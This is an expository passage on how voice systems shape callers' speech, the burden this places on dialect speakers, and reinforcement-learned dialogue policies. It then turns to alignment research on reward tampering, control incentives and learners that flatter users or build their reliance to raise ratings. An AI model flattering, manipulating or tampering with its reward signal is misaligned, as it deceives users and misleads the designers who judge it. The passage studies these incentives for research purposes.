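Seeing the permitted words seems to work less well than hearing them. In another study, Hone and Baber built a voice-controlled cash machine that displayed every available command, but 15 of the 22 users still said something it couldn't accept. Some added "pounds" to an amount, and others asked for cash while the machine was still showing their balance and offering only "service" or "quit". With the spoken menu, callers used a word that wasn't permitted only twice, both times saying "other" instead of "others". The two studies had different tasks and participants,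 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Rejections can also lead users to abandon wording that the system would accept. In the open-question version, 40 of the 78 rejected inputs were acceptable, but the recogniser had missed them. Callers could try again after 35 of these failures, and the best response would have been to repeat the same words. They did so 17 times. The other 18 times they reworded the request, which risked replacing an acceptable phrase with an unacceptable one.

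Long-term users have a similar difficulty. Excluding errors caused by unknown words and constructions, Levow's new users had an error rate of 18%, compared with 10% for the system's developers. Many of the remaining errors came from speaking too soon, too slowly or with long pauses. Hone and Baber suggest that systems explain the reason for a failure where possible, for example by telling a caller to speak more quietly.

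### "Gently coaxing" callers

In *Getting Users to Do What We Want*, a column in the trade magazine Speech Technology, the designer Susan Hura writes that her profession has techniques for "gently coaxing the sort of speech needed from users". She recommends giving an example, as in "Tell me the date of service, like March 14, 2008", because long instructions don't work. A system can also list the available options instead of asking "What else do you need?" She says designers can usually influence callers enough "without calling attention to it", because people follow the conventions of conversation unconsciously.

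Hura's justification is that technology sometimes requires unnatural behaviour, such as clicking a mouse to open a file, and that people get used to it. She adds that systems that understand free-form speech take a lot of work to build and aren't always affordable.

Hura's most difficult case is a caller who asks for a human agent. The system already understands the request, but the company first wants to know what the call is about so that it can choose the right agent, and another question may annoy the caller. Hura thinks designers have to find a way to motivate callers to answer, because answering will save them from being sent to the wrong person. She describes two similar prompts that promise an agent once the caller has answered, and says that one worked very well and the other failed badly. Sending fewer calls to the wrong agent saves the company money and may save the caller time.

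### Who does the adapting

All of these techniques shift work from engineers to users. The main criticism is that users whom recognisers understand less well have to do much more of this work. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) cites tests of recognisers from five large companies in which error rates were up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers. Georgia Tech (2024) reports that in a later comparison of leading recognisers on standard American English and three minority dialects, men who spoke the minority dialects got the least accurate transcripts.

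Mengesha and colleagues had 30 African American users record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke to be understood. Twenty said having to do this bothered them, and five said it made them self-conscious. The researchers had selected people who experienced errors and attributed them to the way they spoke, so these figures don't apply to African Americans in general.

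People generally speak more slowly and clearly to machines, and in the experiment in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, children and adults also raised their pitch for a smart speaker. Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, found that speakers of African American English slowed down and varied their pitch less when they imagined talking to a voice assistant. These changes didn't depend on how often they reported recognition errors, so some of the adjustment is probably a general habit rather than a response to poor recognition.

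But in interviews, users describe doing much more than slowing down. *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 speakers of African American Language, who corrected transcripts, switched to mainstream white English, typed instead of speaking or asked relatives to talk to the device. One said, "I got to change me to interface with this technology", and didn't think it was worth the effort. The multilingual users in *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) also moved their speech closer to white American English, which was more common than trying the assistant in another language.

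*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), the largest of these studies, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves and 27% imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking. Outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire was different, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it." The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it can't show how much heavier the burden is for these communities. Among the communities surveyed, the Tucson participants, most of whom were Native American, reported every type of difficulty most often.

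Some participants blamed themselves even though they knew the systems hadn't been designed for them. One in Tucson always wondered "what am I doing wrong" but also said it wasn't the user's fault. Hone and Baber's callers made a similar mistake when they reworded requests that were already acceptable.

The usual metrics don't capture these burdens. If someone puts on a "white voice" and the assistant understands at once, the exchange counts as a complete success. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how often users correct a system's output, type instead of speaking, or switch to another variety of English.

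A service's measured performance can even improve when users give up. Half of Liang and Wassink's participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, said that they stopped using the technology when it failed. Because the researchers had recruited regular users, many of these people may have given up on a particular task or device rather than on voice technology altogether. But if the callers with the highest error rates stop calling, the service's average error rate falls and its satisfaction score probably rises, even though the service is no better.

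Restrictive prompts are also of limited use to callers whose pronunciation the recogniser handles badly. A menu can tell a caller to say "balance", but the recogniser may still fail to recognise the word when the caller says it. In almost all of the failures with Hone and Baber's spoken menu, the recogniser rejected a permitted word. Better prompts may therefore remove wording errors, which any caller can make, but leave recognition errors, which affect some groups much more than others.

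For some people, adapting to a machine may be useful practice. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* reviews the use of voice assistants by people with dysarthria, a speech disorder that can result from Parkinson's disease. Users may speak more loudly and clearly to be understood by an assistant. According to the review, however, assistants give little feedback on why recognition failed, and users may also change their accents.

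### The designers' reply

Designers can reply that without speech shaping, their systems wouldn't have worked. Hone and Baber's callers completed only about one task in four when the system let them choose their own words. Accepting more synonyms would have covered more of their requests, but it would also have given the recogniser more words to confuse. Zoltan-Ford also pointed out that a designer can never anticipate every wording, which was a serious problem when designers had to list the acceptable phrases by hand.

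This is a good defence of the systems of that time, and callers who got their balance did benefit. But the defence depends on what the technology can do, so a restriction that made sense in 2001 needs a new justification once recognisers can handle free speech. It also doesn't explain why speakers of some dialects should have to adapt more than others. Instead of shaping users' speech to prevent failures, developers can improve the recogniser for the people it understands worst.

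Howard University and Google are trying this with Project Elevate Black Voices, which Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) describes as an effort to broaden the speech data that recognisers learn from. This also takes effort from speakers, who have to supply recordings. About 76% of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to. One of them, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by recognition failures, also wanted to be paid.

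## How the choice of steering passed to learning algorithms

A designer who can't decide between a menu and an open question can build both and compare them, as Hone and Baber did. But each comparison requires its own callers, so researchers could test only a handful of the thousands of designs possible for even a simple telephone service. In the late 1990s, researchers at AT&T Labs began to leave some of these choices to reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning program works by maximising a single number, and it wasn't obvious what that number should be.

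### A formula for satisfaction

Two Italian train-timetable services show why dialogue strategies were hard to compare. One asked callers to confirm the route it had recognized: "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" The other included the route in its next question, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?", and relied on callers to object if it was wrong. The first service completed more requests, but its conversations were about twice as long. Deciding which was better required knowing how much extra time a completed request was worth.

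Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to let callers' satisfaction decide. Researchers give callers set tasks, record the calls, and ask the callers afterwards how satisfied they were. A linear regression then finds the weights with which task success and various costs best predict the satisfaction scores:

performance = α × N(κ) − *w*₁ × N(*c*₁) − *w*₂ × N(*c*₂) − …

Kappa (κ) measures task success as the share of details, such as cities and times, that the system and the caller got right, corrected for lucky guesses. If 79.5% of the details are right and guessing would have produced 7.9%, κ is (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78. The *c* terms measure the effort a dialogue took, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, so that the regression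 can compare seconds with repairs. The regression estimates α and the *w* terms.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight for each timetable service. The method gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The service that asked outright had the higher average κ, 0.83 against 0.66, but its performance score was −0.44, while the other service scored 0.44. The service that was worse at the task came out ahead because its callers made fewer repairs, though its lead wasn't quite statistically significant even in the invented data. The example shows that, under this method, task success counts only to the extent that it predicts satisfaction.

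Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from the other measurements and no longer need to collect ratings. Han and colleagues' reward model does the same for a chatbot by predicting hearts. In both cases, a program learns from predictions of what people will like, based on what earlier users liked. Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that a formula fitted to one system would hold for another.

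### ELVIS and its reward

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) used such a formula to train ELVIS, a system that read people their e-mail over the telephone. ELVIS had three ways of summarising a mailbox, three ways of handling a request that matched several messages, and two styles of conversation. Under system initiative, it announced the number of new messages and told callers what they could say next: "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help for more options." It then asked whether to select messages by sender, and which sender. Under mixed initiative, it said only "I've got your mail" and waited, offering suggestions if the caller fell silent or ELVIS had trouble understanding.

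In Walker's sample calls, a caller who wants to hear about a meeting with Kim needs four utterances under system initiative and two under mixed initiative. Walker thought callers might find the longer route tedious, but it guided them into saying things the system was more likely to understand. Choosing between the two styles therefore meant choosing how much speech shaping to do, and Walker left that choice to the learning program.

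For training, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in all, while ELVIS chose among its options at random. It chose a style of initiative early in each call and kept to it, to avoid confusing the caller. Walker then applied Q-learning, which estimates a value *Q* for every action in every state. In the notation of the first section,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

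where the sum runs over all the states *s*′ that could come next, and max picks the best action *a*′ in each. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it leads to, provided that the system chooses well from then on. ELVIS received no reward until the end of a call, so the calculation carried the final score back to the earlier choices that had led to it. The program repeated the calculation until the values barely changed, and the learned policy was to take the action with the highest *Q* in each state. With only 18 states, there were already 1,062,882 possible policies.

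Walker had earlier argued that no simple reward would do. Completion alone ignored the caller's effort, and satisfaction alone ignored the fact that a system has to help people complete their tasks. The formula she obtained from the training calls combined several measures:

performance = 0.27 × Comp + 0.54 × MRS − 0.09 × BargeIn% + 0.15 × Rejection%

Comp is 1 if the caller reported completing the task and 0 otherwise. MRS, the mean recognition score, reflects how much of the caller's meaning ELVIS understood. If a caller said "Read my messages from Kim" and ELVIS understood only "Read", it got one of two concepts right. BargeIn% is how often callers interrupted, relative to the number of utterances, and Rejection% is how often ELVIS told them it hadn't understood. All four are measured in standard deviations.

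Recognition therefore carries twice the weight of completion. Completion still mattered. Because 85% of the training callers reported success, Comp has a standard deviation of about 0.36, and going from failure to success adds about 0.76 to a call's total. A rise of 1.4 standard deviations in the recognition score adds just as much, so a failed call in which ELVIS recognized the caller's speech unusually well could match a successful one with mediocre recognition.

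The completion term also depends on whether callers believed they had succeeded. Walker could have checked the forms on which they recorded the information from ELVIS, but she used their own reports because earlier results had shown that perceived success predicted satisfaction better. If a caller wrote down the wrong meeting room and thought it was right, the call counted as a success. That makes sense in a formula for predicting satisfaction, but when the formula is used as a reward, the system receives the same reward for a caller's mistaken belief in success as for actual success.

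The positive weight on rejections is odd, since callers presumably disliked hearing that ELVIS hadn't understood them. The recognition score already takes rejections into account, so the extra term may only be correcting for the overlap. Whatever the explanation, a learning program receives a higher reward for more rejections. ELVIS had little opportunity to exploit this, because Walker had fixed what it did when recognition confidence was low.

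The whole formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction on the calls used to fit it, and almost as much, 38%, on calls held back from the fitting. But it left out most of what made callers satisfied or dissatisfied. It also left out the length of the call, so it gave the program no direct incentive to save callers time.

### What ELVIS learned

The program chose system initiative. The table shows averages per call for each style in training, for all training calls, and for the test of the learned policy. The satisfaction score is the sum of survey answers and can range from 8 to 40.

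| Measure | System initiative | Mixed initiative | All training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers reporting success | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Caller's turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Length in seconds | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |

The program seems to have settled on restrictive prompts mainly because ELVIS recognised callers' speech more accurately when it used them. The seven-point difference in reported success is worth about 0.05 in the reward. If the recognition score runs from 0 to 1, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the difference of 0.16 between the two styles is worth at least 0.17, more than three times as much. Recognition improved partly because, after a narrow question, the recogniser was limited to answers to that question.

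Walker points out that the result depended on the reward. Callers could finish their tasks with any version of ELVIS, so a program rewarded only for completion would have found no difference between the strategies. ELVIS learned to steer callers because its reward included how well it understood them, a measure chosen because it predicted their satisfaction.

The survey may have strengthened this connection. Callers rated ELVIS partly by answering whether it had understood them and whether they had known what they could say at each point. Restrictive prompts are meant to improve both. A survey that gave more weight to speed might have produced a different formula and perhaps a different style of conversation.

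Walker tested the learned policy on six new people, who made 18 calls. Satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, which was barely statistically significant. But the recognition score was no better than the training average, and lower than in the training calls that used system initiative. Callers also interrupted about twice as often, which the formula penalises. Of the four terms in the reward, only reported success clearly improved.

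Satisfaction therefore rose without a gain in recognition, the factor the formula weighted most heavily. The new ways of reading and summarising messages may have helped, or these six people may have been more generous raters. Six callers are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The test supports the claim that the learned policy was usable and popular, but it is weak evidence that optimising the formula caused the higher ratings.

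All of these callers were new to ELVIS, and the weights in the formula describe what this group preferred at the time. Walker expected that using such a system regularly might lead people to prefer a different style, which would change the weights.

### NJFun and a reward from the logs

For NJFun, the guide to activities in New Jersey, Singh and colleagues used the same kind of learning with a different reward. A call earned 1 if the system queried its database with exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. A program could check this from the logs. The reward did not depend on whether callers enjoyed the call or thought they had succeeded.

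NJFun could choose between two actions in each of 42 states, which gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. Some of these choices concerned initiative. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?" or tell callers to name an activity. When it repeated a question, it could invite extra information or ask for one item only. In the other states, it chose whether to confirm what it had heard.

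The researchers explored these with 311 training calls from 54 AT&T employees. So few calls were enough because the method evaluates each action in each state instead of testing whole policies. For example, NJFun used its open greeting in 156 calls and its restrictive one in 155, and every call helped to estimate the value of a greeting, whatever happened later. Eight states near the end of the conversation came up fewer than ten times each, so the choices there were less reliable.

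The learned policy began with the open greeting and became more restrictive only when NJFun had to ask again. It mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the threshold varied between activity, place and time, and with how the call had gone so far. Singh and colleagues say they wouldn't have predicted such a detailed pattern for repeated questions.

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to test it. The last four rows give average agreement with a statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

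| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% |
| Overall rating, from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| It was easy to find the place I wanted | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| I knew what I could say | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| NJFun understood what I said | 3.42 | 3.52 |
| I would use NJFun regularly | 2.87 | 2.72 |

Completion rose by 12 percentage points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Two related measures rose significantly. One gave partial credit for incomplete but correct queries, and the other approximated how accurately the system had understood the request. The callers' own ratings hardly changed. Three of the five fell slightly, and none of the changes was significant. Fewer callers gave very high or very low ratings, which Singh and colleagues have no firm explanation for.

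Callers got what they had asked for more often under the learned policy, but a designer who looked only at their ratings would have seen no benefit. This may be because the tasks were assigned. Someone told to look for a museum in Morristown may not much mind getting a longer list that includes museums elsewhere. The ratings might have differed more if the callers had been planning real outings.

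The improvement was also uneven. Completion rose from 46% to 69% in the last four of the six tasks but fell from 66% to 55% in the first two, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy suited people who had already learned how to use NJFun, because most of the training calls came from callers who had already done at least two tasks. This would fit the open greeting, which gives newcomers no hint of what to say. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have differed in other ways. If they are right, the program raised its average completion rate while serving newcomers, the callers who needed the most help, less well.

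Random choices are an easy standard to beat, so the researchers also estimated how ordinary hand-designed policies would have done, using the training calls in which NJFun's random choices happened to match each policy. The learned policy had an average reward of 0.67 on the 12 calls that matched it. A rule of always asking open questions and always confirming came second, with 0.27 on 11 calls, but the difference wasn't significant. Always using system initiative and always confirming came last, with −0.6 on five calls.

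The figure of 0.67 is probably too high, because the program selected this policy for doing well in the training calls, including those 12. In the test with new callers, the policy's average reward was only 0.27, the same as the estimate for the simple rule of open questions and constant confirmation. The learned policy was clearly workable, but these results don't show that it was better than the best rule a designer might have written.

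ELVIS, whose reward was based on user satisfaction, learned to begin calls with restrictive prompts, while NJFun, whose reward was based on task completion, learned to begin with open ones. The systems differed in too many other ways to attribute this to their rewards. ELVIS had to keep the same style throughout a call, whereas NJFun could start with an open question and fall back on a narrower one. They also used different kinds of recogniser and did different tasks. Neither experiment trained two versions of the same system on different rewards, which would have shown the effect of the reward directly.

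### Letting the system choose its primes

The learning programs in ELVIS and NJFun chose between kinds of question. In *Automated two-way entrainment to improve spoken dialog system performance*, Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso (2013) automated a finer choice, which individual words a system uses to prime its callers. In their 2011 study, they had replaced one set of primes with another for all callers, whereas the new system chose its words separately for each caller, during the call.

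The system adopted the caller's word unless that word made the system perform worse. In that case, it used a different word in its own prompts so that the caller might pick it up. For example, if a caller asked for the "following" bus and the recogniser kept missing the word, the system could start talking about the "next" bus. Lopes and colleagues describe this as proposing a new conceptual pact.

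A good prime still had to be easy for the recogniser and a normal word in context. A 2014 profile of Lopes by the CMU Portugal Program, which funded his visits to Carnegie Mellon, reports that he put the mechanism on the live Let's Go bus service in Pittsburgh. He also built Noctívago, a similar service for night buses in Lisbon, but it was not yet open to the public.

The 2013 version used rules to choose words. In tests with two systems, the estimated rate of dialogue errors fell by 10% and the number of turns per call by 6%, both in relative terms. *From rule-based to data-driven lexical entrainment models in spoken dialog systems* (Lopes, Eskenazi and Trancoso, 2015) replaced the rules with a model trained on data. In live tests, callers used fewer words outside the system's vocabulary, the word error rate fell, and the system understood more of the details callers gave.

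This is speech shaping in the full sense. A program chose whom to steer, when, and towards which word, and callers weren't told to change anything. Yet the procedure is more considerate than many hand-designed ones. Zoltan-Ford's program rejected requests it could have carried out, while Lopes and colleagues' system tried to change callers' words only when they caused difficulty. The system was also meant to adapt to callers. Lopes told the CMU Portugal Program that adopting a caller's preferred word was intended to make the conversation more engaging.

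The system probably asks some users to adapt more than others. It proposes a new word when performance suffers, so people whose dialect the recogniser handles badly would be asked to change their vocabulary more often, even if the new word was no easier to recognise.

### Sentences written in advance

None of these systems could invent a new way to influence callers. ELVIS filled in templates that its designers had written, and Lopes and colleagues' system chose among alternative terms for its prompts. In NJFun, all 4.4 trillion policies drew on the same ten prompts for requesting information and three templates for confirming it. Although there were too many policies to examine individually, a person could read the 13 items in a couple of minutes and see that none of them flattered callers, misled them about the results or asked for a good rating.

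Singh and colleagues imposed this restriction because NJFun acted at random with real callers during training, so every possible sequence of prompts had to make sense and allow the caller to finish the task. They contrast this with earlier experiments on simulated users, in which the program could say goodbye at the start of the conversation. Real callers would have hung up if NJFun had experimented so freely. The designers therefore made the obvious decisions themselves and left to the program only those on which experts disagreed.

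ELVIS and NJFun also learned in one batch. Researchers collected training calls, computed a policy from them, and then ran the system on that policy without further learning. People could therefore inspect the policy before the system used it. Walker, for instance, noticed that the learned method of summarising messages depended on knowing how far the caller had got with an assigned task. A real service wouldn't know this, so she replaced the learned method with a simpler rule before the test. She expected that later systems could learn during the conversation, once a program could calculate the reward.

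Designers may limit a system to a list of approved sentences and still misjudge how those sentences affect callers. The primes that Lopes and colleagues tried in 2011 were ordinary words, and no one reading the list would have guessed that callers might think the system had become faster. NJFun's confirmation questions are also ordinary, but a program trained on ratings could learn to ask them because they reassure callers, even when there is no mistake to correct.

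## Why a learner rewarded by its user can gain from changing the user

NJFun's learning program had a record of each conversation but not of the caller's standards. A model has to include those standards to show what a learner could gain by changing its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes them by splitting the state into two parts, *s* and θ (theta). The conversation and the world around it are described by *s*. The user's cognitive state is θ, which covers everything that affects how the user judges what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. For a telephone service, θ can also include the caller's habits of speech.

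An action *a* can change both parts, with probability

*P*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

and the reward depends on both:

*r* = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ)

A learner can therefore raise its reward by improving *s*, for example by finding the right bus, or by changing the user's θ so that the user rates the same bus higher.

### Priming against flattery

Suppose a telephone service for bus times can handle a call in three ways, and callers rate it from 1 to 5 afterwards. The numbers are invented.

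| What the system does | Calls that succeed | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 60% | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Priming prompt | 70% | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Neutral prompt and flattering close | 60% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Each average weights the two ratings by how often calls succeed and fail. For the flattering close, the average is 0.6 × 4.3 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 3.7.

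A learner rewarded for success, checked against what the caller wanted, will settle on priming, which changes how callers speak (*u* in the first section) and gets more of them on to the right bus. If the reward is the caller's rating, the learner will settle on flattery, which changes how callers judge (*g*) but doesn't get more of them on to the right bus.

In this example, priming would have to raise the success rate to 85% to match the reward from flattery. Flattery adds 0.8 to the rating of a failed call and only 0.3 to that of a successful one, so it adds more reward when more calls fail. If it added just 0.1 to each, priming would produce the higher reward, so the result depends on how strongly callers respond to flattery.

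A system that used both the priming prompt and flattery would earn 0.7 × 4.3 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.85. Adding the flattery wouldn't change how often callers got the right bus, but it could mislead the designers. They would see the average rise from 3.2 to 3.85 and might attribute this to better service, which accounts for at most 0.2 of the increase.

### How a second call changes the calculation

Suppose that the same person calls twice, and that the system can prime or flatter the caller in each call, but not both. Suppose also that flattery works slowly. Flattery in the first call leaves that call's ratings at 4 and 2, but it makes the caller more lenient in the second call, where the ratings rise to 4.3 and 2.8.

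For a single call, flattery is now the worse choice, earning 3.2 against 3.4 for priming. Over two calls, priming both times earns 3.4 + 3.4 = 6.8, while flattering first and priming second earns 3.2 + 3.85 = 7.05. The system loses 0.2 in the first call and gains 0.45 in the second, and it would gain another 0.45 in every further call while the caller stayed lenient. A learner rewarded for checked success would still prime both times, because flattering first would lower its expected successes from 1.4 to 1.3.

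A learner's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its rewards. Many learners also multiply each later reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), so that distant rewards count for less. In this example, flattery increases the learner's total discounted reward if 0.45γ is greater than 0.2, that is, if γ is above about 0.44.

Carroll and colleagues' main example has the same structure. A system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who dislikes them. He values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later showing at +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third step onwards, so the system gains from having changed him.

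The same paper proves a more general result for users who have two possible cognitive states and can't return to the original one after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy changes the user when the horizon is long enough. The reward lost at the start doesn't alter this, because it is lost only once. In the bus example, the long-run average is 3.85 with the change and 3.4 without it.

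Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, applies similar reasoning to an AI system that can only give advice. The user's reliance changes, meaning how often the user simply does what the adviser recommends. For example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The adviser's reward in each round is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance, because users who defer to an adviser question its answers less.

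In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 in that round. It also raises reliance from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gains over the 14 remaining rounds of a 15-round session total about 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session, the gains over the 15 remaining rounds total about 0.102. The best policy therefore never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. With no limit on the session, it would keep building reliance until the user followed the advice automatically at least 47% of the time.

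The adviser and its reward are the same in both cases, so testing it in short sessions could miss what it would learn to do in long ones. The exact threshold means little outside the example, because Oberman chose the numbers and assumed the link between reliance and approval. The model also keeps the user's preferences fixed, and Oberman leaves the effect of advice on those preferences to future work.

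Longer horizons can also weaken the incentive. Suppose that in the bus example, flattery works on the first call, but callers later see through it and rate their second call half a point lower than they otherwise would. Flattering and then priming now earns 3.7 + 2.9 = 6.6, less than the 6.8 for priming twice, so a learner that considers both calls won't flatter, though one that considers only the first still will. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

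A short horizon rules out influence that takes more steps than the learner considers, and it can make slow influence not worthwhile. But it still allows influence that works immediately, and it can leave out the long-term downsides that would have discouraged that influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is certain to remove every incentive to influence users.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

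Designers rarely have numbers like these before a system goes into service. They can still find out something about its incentives from a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw decisions as squares, the reward as a diamond and other variables as circles. Arrows show direct causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. For the bus service with a reward based on ratings, the main chains are:

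system's wording → caller's words → success → rating

system's wording → caller's standard → rating

Everitt and colleagues use the term instrumental control incentive for cases where a system can affect its reward by way of a particular variable. To test for one, they imagine giving variable *X* the value it would have had under another decision, *d*, while everything else stays as it is under the best policy. If the expected reward *U* changes, and would change for every best policy, there is an incentive to control *X*:

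E[*U*(*X*ᵈ)] ≠ E[*U*]

In the one-call example, a learner rewarded by ratings does best by flattering the caller, which earns an average of 3.7. If flattery did not change the caller's standard and all else were equal, the average would be 3.2. The learner therefore has an incentive to control the standard. A learner rewarded for checked success does best by priming, and it has no such incentive because its success rate stays at 70% whatever the caller's standard is.

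But both learners have an incentive to control the caller's words. The test detects ordinary speech shaping as readily as flattery, so a designer still has to decide which control incentives are acceptable.

Designers can use the diagram to rule out a control incentive without knowing any of the numbers. A control incentive on *X* is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision through *X* to the reward. When the reward is checked success, no arrow leads from the caller's standard to the reward, so the system has no control incentive on that standard. Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. One path runs from the posts through changes in the user's opinions to the clicks. The system might, for instance, stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

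A path in the diagram doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because the variables along it may hardly affect each other. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so flattery that adds 0.5 to ratings looks the same as flattery that adds 0.001. The result also depends on drawing the right arrows. A designer who overlooked the effect of the closing remark on callers' standards would leave out that arrow, and the diagram wouldn't show the problem.

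*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of diagram to study horizons. It proves that a learner trained in the ordinary way has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a learner trained only on the reward for its current step has none beyond that step. If a step is one call, the second learner gains nothing from flattery that works only on the next call, but it can still gain from flattery that works during the current call. The paper acknowledges this remaining incentive and gives the example of persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well.

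### Reward tampering

Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides it into two types according to which part of the process the system interferes with.

In reward function tampering, the system changes the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. The paper illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent can make rocks count as well by stepping on certain squares that change its reward. Reward function tampering includes feedback tampering, in which the system influences the human feedback that trains its reward function.

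In what the paper calls RF-input tampering, the reward function stays the same but receives false information. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, so that the reward function counts diamonds that aren't there.

Everitt and colleagues do not count exploiting a badly written reward as tampering. If ELVIS had learned to reject more of what callers said because its formula rewarded rejections, that would not have been tampering, since the formula would have worked as written.

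The paper mentions the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If this is true and the intended task is to provide useful content, the paper counts it as tampering with the reward process. It doesn't classify influence on a person who gives live ratings as either reward function tampering or RF-input tampering, but its definitions suggest how to do so. A caller who rates a call acts as the reward function, so flattery that makes the caller more lenient is reward function tampering. If the ratings also train a reward model, the flattery is feedback tampering. Falsely telling the caller that a bus runs at 10:30 is RF-input tampering, because the caller applies the usual standard to false information.

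The two types are harder to separate with people than in a grid world. Telling a caller that most callers are delighted with the service might lower their standards or persuade them that their own call went better than it did. The rating goes up in both cases, and the log looks the same.

Priming falls outside both types as long as the caller judges the outcome as before. The definition therefore separates priming from flattery, which the test for control incentives did not do. But it depends on what the designer intended. A system tampers with its reward function when it breaks conditions that the designer assumed would hold, and Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify such tampering from the states, actions and rewards alone. An unnecessary confirmation that reassures callers may be tampering, depending on whether the designer meant ratings to reflect reassurance.

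### Whose standards should count

In the bus example, callers' original and lenient standards don't conflict. Priming scores higher than the neutral prompt by both the original standard (3.4 against 3.2) and the lenient one (3.85 against 3.7). Flattery doesn't improve the service by either standard, unless callers value the kind words for their own sake. A learner rewarded by ratings prefers flattery only because it compares ratings given under the original standard with ratings given under the lenient standard that flattery produces. Carroll and colleagues note that maximising users' ratings as they come in can lead to the wrong choice even when all of a user's possible standards agree.

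The standards do conflict in Bob's case. He now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it to show them all the time. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food, so the assistant can't follow both instructions.

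Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose standards a system should satisfy:

| Objective | Standards that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Can reward making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
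| Natural shifts | Those the user would probably have had without the system | Rules out aiming for anything better, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | May prevent the system from doing much at all |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Allows immediate influence and limits what the system can do |
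| Privileged reward | A set chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that is always judged by the user's initial standards gains nothing by making the user more lenient. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and such a system would ignore those changes. Regular users of ELVIS might outgrow its restrictive prompts, but a learner tied to their first impressions would keep using those prompts. In a more serious example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a client who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages that thinking even though he would have come to question it.

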